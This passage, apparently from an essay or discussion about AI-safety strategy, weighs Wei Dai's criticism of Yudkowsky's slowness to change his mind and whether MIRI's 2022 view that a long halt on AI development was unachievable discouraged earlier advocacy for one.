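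A third participant, after rereading the old debates, credited Dai with being right early but did not think Yudkowsky had been especially overconfident. Yudkowsky had treated augmentation as a reasonable strategy for others and had said he might change course if the direct approach failed. Elsewhere, Dai praised Yudkowsky for being able to change his mind, but wrote that it sometimes takes him years and that the delay is harmful.

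MIRI's record in 2022 gives Dai's charge some support. Its staff were telling people that a long halt was unachievable, so readers who trusted MIRI had good reason to work on something else. But MIRI was too small to keep governments or the public from listening to others. Most people began to pay attention only after ChatGPT appeared, so an earlier campaign might have found few listeners, though it could have drafted treaties and trained advocates before people started listening.
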